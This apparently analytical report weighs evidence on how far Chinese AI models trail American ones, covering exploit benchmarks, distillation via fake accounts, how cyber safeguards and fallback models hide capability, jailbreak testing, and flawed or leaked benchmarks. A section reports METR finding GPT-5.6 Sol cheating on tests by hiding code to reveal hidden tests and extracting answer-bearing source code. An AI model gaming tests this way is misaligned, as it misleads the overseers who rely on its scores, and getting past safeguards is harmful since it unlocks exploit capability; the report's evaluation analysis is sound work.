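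The company also opened a public register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. noze's *GLM-5.3* found that only 53 were disclosed on 18 August and the rest were under embargo. Clouditera Security had submitted 56% of the total, and university laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai had submitted several hundred more. Outsiders can't check the embargoed entries or tell how much of the work the model did, so the register is weak evidence of GLM-5.3's skill.

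Testers found that the released model was still dangerous. Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models on its cyber index. In another Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 started from security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits need only one click from the victim.

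The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China go further in a report, concluding that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. In September, an unnamed American AI developer said publicly that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

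ExploitBench scores give this claim some support, because Z.ai's 54.4% is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two testers may have used different set-ups. But building exploits is only one part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. A five-month lag on one skill is also consistent with Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for cyber skills in general.

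It is unclear whether Z.ai weakened the model during the two weeks, because "strengthen" could mean two different changes. A developer can train a model to refuse requests, which hides a skill but leaves it in the weights. It can also try to remove the skill, for example by training the model to do badly at certain tasks, so that the released weights are less capable than the ones it keeps. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Restoring a missing skill would require training the model again.

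A tester could check for this by running the same tasks on the hosted model before the release and on the weights afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for GLM-5.3. Its strong results on exploits make a drastic removal unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Earlier models show little sign of removal. UK AISI ran into occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly on reverse engineering, and got past them by asking again.

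### From the best release to the best system

A released model is a better guide to its developer's ability when the developer has a reason to publish its best work. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek compete for users mainly by releasing weights. Alibaba publishes some models and sells others only as hosted services, but the hosted models have not been much stronger. Two of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus and the preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, scored 149.1 and 150.2 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's open-weight K2.6, released on the same day as the Max preview, scored 151.6. So in April 2026, including the hosted Chinese models would not have raised an American analyst's estimate of the Chinese frontier.

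A Chinese analyst who judged OpenAI by its open-weight model would have badly underestimated the company. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150. That gap is larger than the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026. American companies make their money from hosted models, so their open-weight releases give only a weak lower bound on the capability of their strongest systems.

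A ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the American lead to allow for unreleased models, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. If that is right, a public lag of seven months puts China's best systems about nine months behind America's. The two months are one writer's estimate, which would be wrong if a Chinese developer started to hold models back.

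Inferring a state's capability from a developer's is even less certain, because a state agency could train a released model further. GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how much that might add. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, and two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. According to eWeek, the company attributes the new cyber skills to post-training, the training that follows the main run. Different testers produced the two scores, so part of the difference may come from the set-up. But if post-training explains most of it, a state agency could make a similar improvement in a few months without announcing it.

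China's shortage of chips would be the main obstacle to building a much stronger general model. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. A secret Chinese programme would probably have to take chips from companies that already have too few. Beijing could do that, or pool the work of several companies, but a large diversion would probably show up as weaker or later public models.

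### Copied ability

The other complication is that some of a released model's ability may have come from a foreign model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this legitimately, for example when Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. American companies object when a competitor collects their models' answers in bulk, against the terms of service, to train a rival model.

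The evidence that Chinese labs collected outputs from American models is fairly strong. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It identified them from network addresses, request data and other signs that set them apart from normal customers, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. The House committees go further and find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

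The number of messages doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but said the company could not quantify them precisely. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. A model could also pick up this habit from chatbot text on the internet, so it is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

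Distillation works. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning, and the small model was still far weaker than the original. Catching up with a frontier model takes much more data, and American developers hide most of their models' reasoning.

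IFP has made the most explicit attempt to estimate the effect in months. It calculates that the 16-fold difference in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to what the tests show.

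If every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage are worth a little over three months each. Distillation would then help Chinese developers about as much as having four times the chips. But the agreement with the observed lag is weaker support for this estimate than it seems, because any other advantage that let Chinese developers do more with their chips would also close the gap. Evidence on distillation at this scale is also scarce. ChinaTalk's author thinks more efficient methods can't have closed much of the gap, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so find them at least as fast.

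Other estimates are broadly similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic says the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes on chip exports, access to foreign cloud computing and distillation. That figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the estimate, since it wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale.

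Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, disputes that distillation matters this much. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She accepts that the campaigns happened and gave Chinese developers some benefit, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She argues that it produces training data, but a developer still needs good algorithms, enough chips and a skilled team to turn that data into a strong model. Chinese researchers are also inventive, and secrets are stolen in other ways. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, over confidential files that were largely about AI chips.

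Some of what she describes requires no theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points to gossip among researchers, people changing jobs and teams reconstructing a method from public information. Once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others know that it is worth trying. The ChinaTalk article adds that companies selling training data and practice tasks often charge much less for them a few months later, so a developer that follows saves money by waiting. It therefore estimates that American progress is worth more than 6.5 months to China, and that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without it. The article and Toner agree that Chinese developers benefit from American work in several ways, and disagree mostly about how much of that benefit comes from distillation.

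How a model got its abilities doesn't affect what a rival can do with it. A hacker with GLM-5.3 can write the same Firefox exploits whether Z.ai discovered the training methods or took them from Claude. But the source of those abilities does help predict what the developer could do alone. A developer that relies on copying will probably trail the models it copies and is less likely to have a far better one hidden away. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has made a similar argument to his staff. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, reasoning that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead, according to a Chinese news report paraphrased in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information instead attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

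Copying can also distort an analyst's view of American companies. The House committees describe firms in the United States adapting Chinese open-weight models, and such a model can appear in another product under a new name, with no mention of its origin. A Chinese analyst who tests that product may credit an American developer with capabilities that came from China.

Recent restrictions on distillation offer a way to test the competing estimates. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If distillation shortens China's lag by half a year, the lag should grow over the next few generations of models. The test will be imperfect, because resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and the code and commands that a model writes remain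 visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese developers can train on this output and check the code by running it. Anthropic also expects distillers to find ways around its measures.

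## What hosted models and product launches show

A foreign government can test a hosted model through the same access that distillers use to collect its answers. Chinese observers have few other ways to examine the leading American systems, whose weights are not public. American observers sometimes start in the same position. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that, until then, outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves.

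### What a customer can measure

A tester with an API account can write a program that sends the model a set of tasks, scores the answers, and records how fast the text arrives and what each task costs. The tester can check the context length, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, by hiding a few facts in a very long document and asking about them. K3 accepts up to a million tokens, but a model may accept that much text and still fail to use some of it.

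Accuracy is the best evidence of capability, because speed also depends on the developer's chips and on how many other customers are using them. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026), but its developer, Moonshot, was short of computing power that week.

A hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, can change overnight. A tester can detect changes by running the same private tasks every few weeks, but a jump in scores could mean that the developer replaced the weights, rewrote the hidden instructions sent with each request, or loosened the safeguards.

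The developer can also monitor the test. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps data from business customers of its strongest models for 30 days to detect malicious use. Anthropic says it will not train on this data. Still, a foreign agency that sends hundreds of hacking tasks reveals its interests to the company, and Anthropic can close the account.

### How safeguards hide ability

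On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, which makes it possible to estimate how much capability safeguards hide. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1 has identical weights but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that these vetted users are all in the United States for now.

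Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which ones to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Because the safeguards consistently intervened on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

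In one of these tests, the model receives crashes found in an old version of Firefox and has to turn them into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.8% with safeguards off and 0% with them on, according to Anthropic's earlier report on that model. A foreign tester using Fable 5.1 would therefore measure at most about 9%, and possibly zero, even though the underlying weights can score 98%. Safeguards also cut Opus 4.8's score on the vulnerability test CyberGym from 78.8% to 1.0%.

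A change in safeguards can also look like a change in skill. Fable 5.1 lets customers search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 blocked more often. But on Anthropic's own test of finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. A customer who compared the two Fable models might report a large improvement in a skill that had hardly changed.

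OpenAI restricts its strongest model too. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a tester who counts refusals as failures could rank it below much weaker models.

A tester can try to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt or set-up that makes the model comply anyway. Anthropic tests for this with an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the protected model per task and can go back and try another approach whenever it is blocked. The company considers jailbreaking its cyber safeguards extremely difficult but possible. A state agency could make far more than 400 calls, so it may see more of the model's ability than ordinary customers do.

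Safeguards interfered little with the government tests of GLM-5.2 and K3, so they mostly distort Chinese estimates of American models' hacking skills. Developers have little reason to block mathematics requests, so Chinese and American testers can measure rival models' mathematical ability about equally well.

### Which model answered, and how hard it tried

A tester needs to know which model produced each answer, and Anthropic makes this fairly easy. AESOP Academy (2026) explains that when Fable 5 declines a request, the API marks the response as a refusal but reports the request as successful. A test program that ignores the refusal mark would record a wrong answer. Customers can also have the API automatically retry the request on another Claude model. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8, and the combination scored four points higher on the firm's index than Opus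 4.8 alone. The combined score is a lower bound on what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

Other developers may not say which model produced an answer. A developer could send easy requests to a cheaper model to save money, or use a stronger one when it recognises a well-known test, and the customer would see only text. The people who tried Ox Alpha in August did not even know that it came from Z.ai.

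The tester also has limited control over reasoning effort, which determines how long a model works on a problem before answering. In DeepSeek's tests of V4 Pro, changing this setting raised a score from near zero to near 40%. K3 launched with maximum effort as the default, and Moonshot planned to add lower settings later, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Demand*. A tester who repeats a test after such an update needs to check that the setting is still the same.

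Testing a model at every available setting gives some idea of how much better it could do. If the score is still rising at the top setting, the model would probably do better with more computing. But a developer can go beyond the settings it sells, for example by running thousands of copies on one problem and keeping the best result. Even small changes help. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, Mythos 5.1's average rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16 when the benchmark's software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early.

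Anthropic's own testers can also write the beginning of the model's answer, or part of its reasoning, and have the model continue. Customers cannot do this with the newer Claude models, and they see only summaries of the reasoning. So even without safeguards, an outsider has fewer ways to bring out a hosted model's full ability than its developer has.

### How votes become a ranking

Much of the publicity around a new model comes from public preference rankings, and the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports and games:

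p = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here p is the probability that model A beats model B, β_A and β_B are their strengths, and σ is the logistic function. The formula is the same as CAISI's, except that the opponent's strength replaces the task's difficulty. Arena estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and two models can be compared even if no vote has compared them directly.

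On 16 July K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, with 1,679 points. Fable 5 had 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Arena's ratings traditionally follow the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, K3's 48-point lead means it would win about 57% of votes against Fable 5.

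In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million votes on 243 models and found that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result, which can improve their position on the leaderboard. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Part of the advantage is luck, because each rating contains some random error. The highest of 27 ratings will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

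Arena replied that these simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, which would turn an even contest into 52 to 48. This advantage shrinks as new votes come in. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped.

Arena is probably right that luck matters little once a model has thousands of new votes, but private testing still lets a developer pick the version Arena's users like best. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. Developers can also train a model to suit Arena's users. In another of the paper's experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on Arena-style requests from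 23.5% to 49.9%, though an AI rather than people judged the answers. A version chosen or trained this way does win more votes, but it may be no better at anything else.

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allow developers to test several anonymous versions of a model and withdraw them. Arena now labels a rating preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. K3 reached first place on its launch day, and Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, so people had probably voted on an anonymous version before then.

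### Why Kimi K3 could be first and still behind

Differences in what the tests measure could explain K3's mixed results without any private testing. Arena (2026) describes the frontend tasks as requests from real users building apps and websites. Those users can see straight away whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but they are unlikely to notice a security hole or code that will be hard to maintain. K3 did slightly worse on broader tests, ranking second on the testing company Vals AI's index and third on Artificial Analysis's, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed the strongest closed models overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 was much further behind at writing browser exploits.

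Reactions to K3's launch claimed more than this evidence supported. Two days after the launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", saying that K3 had helped cut the gap from months to weeks. Interconnects estimated a gap of three to five months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's success at building websites does not contradict his estimate, which was about a different skill.

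### Prices, waiting lists and revenue

The launch gave better evidence about Moonshot's chips. On 19 July the company stopped selling new subscriptions because 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to the limit of its capacity. TechNode (2026) reported that Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers and said it would reopen sales in batches as it added capacity. Customers could still use the API, according to Interconnects. Moonshot also announced separate subscriptions for coding and general use to match computing power to demand more precisely.

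A shortage had already led Moonshot to tighten its API limits after it released K2.5 in January, and some business customers committed tens of millions of dollars to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In the same month Z.ai limited new sign-ups for its coding plan to 20% of their previous daily number, AI CERTs reports.

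An observer can conclude that demand exceeded the computing power these companies had set aside for customers. Their total computing power is harder to infer, because they can also use their chips for training. Interconnects argues that Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve than American ones and could use more of their computing power for new models. Moonshot may have closed sales partly to protect its next training run, since serving more customers would leave less computing power for training. A popular product could therefore slow its research.

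Publishing the weights eases the shortage, since other companies can run K3 on their own chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as a competitive advantage. Once the weights are out, waiting lists at Moonshot are a poor measure of how widely people can use its model.

Prices are even harder to interpret. A low price may reflect an efficient model, a small one, cheap electricity or a company willing to lose money to gain users. Fortune (2026) notes that power costs less in China than in many parts of the United States. In July Tencent extended a free trial of its Hy3 model, and outsiders can't infer from that what the model costs to run or how good it is.

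Usage is a poor guide to a model's peak ability because most customers do not need the best model. In the week of K3's launch, Chinese models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. None of the five came from Moonshot. Businesses often choose cheaper models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and keep expensive ones for their hardest problems.

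Moonshot's revenue shows the same thing. It grew from an annual rate of just over $100 million in early March to about $300 million in June. The June figure comes from a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV. This growth came before K3, while the company's best models were still months behind the American frontier.

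## How far to trust developers' own scores and technical reports

Foreign customers can hardly measure the hacking skill of the strongest American models, because safeguards block the tests. The developers can, and they publish some of the results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, with production safeguards switched off. Anyone else who wants to know what the model can do without safeguards has to rely on OpenAI or on testers it invites. Such scores can be far from a model's real ability even when they are reported honestly.

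### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified, which both DeepSeek and CAISI used to evaluate V4 Pro, was long the standard test of programming skill. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model reads a description of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else.

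OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified in 2024. For its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test fails every solution that lacks a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description. Others check for features that the description leaves out. These faults lower scores because a correct fix can fail. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

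Models score higher on a benchmark when its answers have leaked into their training data. On a 500-task benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added six points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests require a setting called edit_only that the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Google's did so for one task from its identification number alone. In CAISI's tests on this benchmark, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points, a gap small enough that differences in memorisation could explain it.

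OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

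If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers marked as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also look up answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

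Unpublished tasks can also be faulty. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that usually take specialists hours or days, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the organisation corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026.

Hacking tests are especially prone to leaks because they use real software flaws, and maintainers often publish the details. OpenAI therefore built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it, down from 100% on the original, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and OpenAI may count only complete exploits on the new test. Still, memorization may also have raised GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on the original test.

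### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

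On 3 September, the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping and summarising reasoning. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with that harness.

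Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. OpenAI's own table makes the same comparison and mentions the change of harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

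The right score depends on the analyst's purpose. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with a Chinese model, unless the Chinese model also gets software designed for it. The 99.9% score is better for estimating the most that Astra can do, because a lower bound on its ability should rest on the best valid result. ARC Prize ran that test itself on games it had not published, and OpenAI says it did not design the features for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

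### Whether cheating counts

How evaluators treat cheating can affect a model's score even more than the harness does. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests frontier models, found this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

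METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes would give over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures its skill at finding holes in a test instead. METR still concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so the independent tester also relied on the developer's numbers.

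### Choosing results and versions

A company can also publish accurate scores but emphasise the flattering ones. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and opens its announcement with FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. Further down, it reports that Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which scored 65.7. It also reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, while Fable 5.1 scored 65%.

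Developers can also choose among several runs of the same test. According to a note under OpenAI's table, each score is the highest at any effort setting. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches its result at a lower setting.

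Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores changed within about a day. Astra's error rate on OpenAI's internal test of how often a model makes things up fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. That tier has 41 private problems, so the initial drop amounts to four problems. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained between one and two points on a medical test. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the software and the run.

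The version a developer tests may also differ from the one it sells. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, when other companies' models solved less than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%, which matched a lower score included in OpenAI's December results. BusinessGhana reports several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI had tested a version with much more computing power, and ARC Prize confirmed that every released version was smaller than the one ARC Prize had tested before release. Epoch AI also thought that OpenAI might have used better software. In addition, Epoch AI had tested o3 on a set of 290 problems, while an earlier set had 180.

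The gap was similar for the smaller o3-mini, with OpenAI claiming over 32% and Epoch AI measuring 11%, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The o3 claim drew more criticism because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development, which Epoch AI disclosed only after the announcement.

The claim about o3 was misleading to customers but would have been useful to a rival government, because it described a system that OpenAI had in December 2024, even if that system was too expensive to sell.

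Meta faced a similar dispute in 2025, when it advertised scores for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one developers could use. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

Practice has improved since then. OpenAI now states that it runs its tests in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give different results. It also notes when it has tested a model without safeguards. ARC Prize published its own scores for Astra on launch day, whereas Epoch AI's test of o3 came four months after OpenAI's claim. Internal tests are still hard to assess. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, doesn't say how many questions the hallucination test contains.

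### Perfect scores that nobody confirmed

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each said that one of its AI models had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants, all under 20, had perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said that it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and allowed no human help. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard, cites no source for either result except the companies.

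Confirmation was better in 2025, when Google announced that its model had earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Dawn, Google quoted the IMO's president confirming the score. The Express Tribune reports that IMO judges certified the results of the companies that had coordinated with them.

To confirm the 2026 claims, the organisers would have had to announce which solutions they had graded, when they received them and how many points they gave. The companies could also have published the solutions, since any competent mathematician can check a proof. Correct proofs would still not show that the models had worked alone, because the companies received the problems after the human contestants had taken the exam, when solutions may already have been available elsewhere. An outsider would also need a record of the run, including the model version,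 the computing time, the number of attempts, and who or what chose the final answers. Running the model again on new problems of similar difficulty would give even stronger evidence.

The claims are plausible, though. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he gave the same problems to four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that all scored 42 out of 42. If he graded the answers correctly, perfect scores reveal little about where Huawei and Xiaohongshu stand among the leading developers.

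### What technical reports leave out

Technical reports could help outsiders judge such claims by explaining how a developer built its model. Most of the leading American reports contain many test results but little about computing power, data or methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The announcement of Astra credits "years of research and big bets" in the main stages of training but gives almost no detail about them. Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds of pages, mostly about safety tests, and describe the training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and text that Anthropic generated itself.

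Chinese developers that publish weights often explain more about training. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the type and number of chips, and the length of the final run. The V4 report also covers training methods, including the use of specialist models. But the V3 report does not identify the sources of the training text. A developer can also publish accurate figures for one run while leaving out the experiments that came before it.

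The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares developers more systematically. It awards points for disclosing how companies build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the use and effects of their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored for the first time in 2025, were below average despite publishing their models' weights. IBM scored 95, but it is not competing to build the most capable models.

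The index is a poor measure of how much a foreign analyst can learn. Much of it covers topics like how a company acquires data or monitors its users, which reveal little about capability. A report that explains a training method in detail may score low and still be very useful to a rival.

Peer review can also bring out details that a developer has omitted. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, R1, after eight outside experts had reviewed it. During the review, DeepSeek added information about the training data, safety tests and cost. Leading language models had rarely, if ever, been peer reviewed before.

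The review also addressed whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on those models' answers, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many of them. R1 could therefore have gained some ability from them indirectly. The reviewers judged the paper and DeepSeek's replies but did not audit the data or repeat the training, so the review made DeepSeek's account more complete without confirming all of it.

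### Reasons to report high and low scores

Forlini notes that high scores help companies win customers and hire researchers. They also impress investors, which matters to OpenAI because it may sell shares to the public in 2027. National prestige adds to the pressure to score well in both the United States and China.

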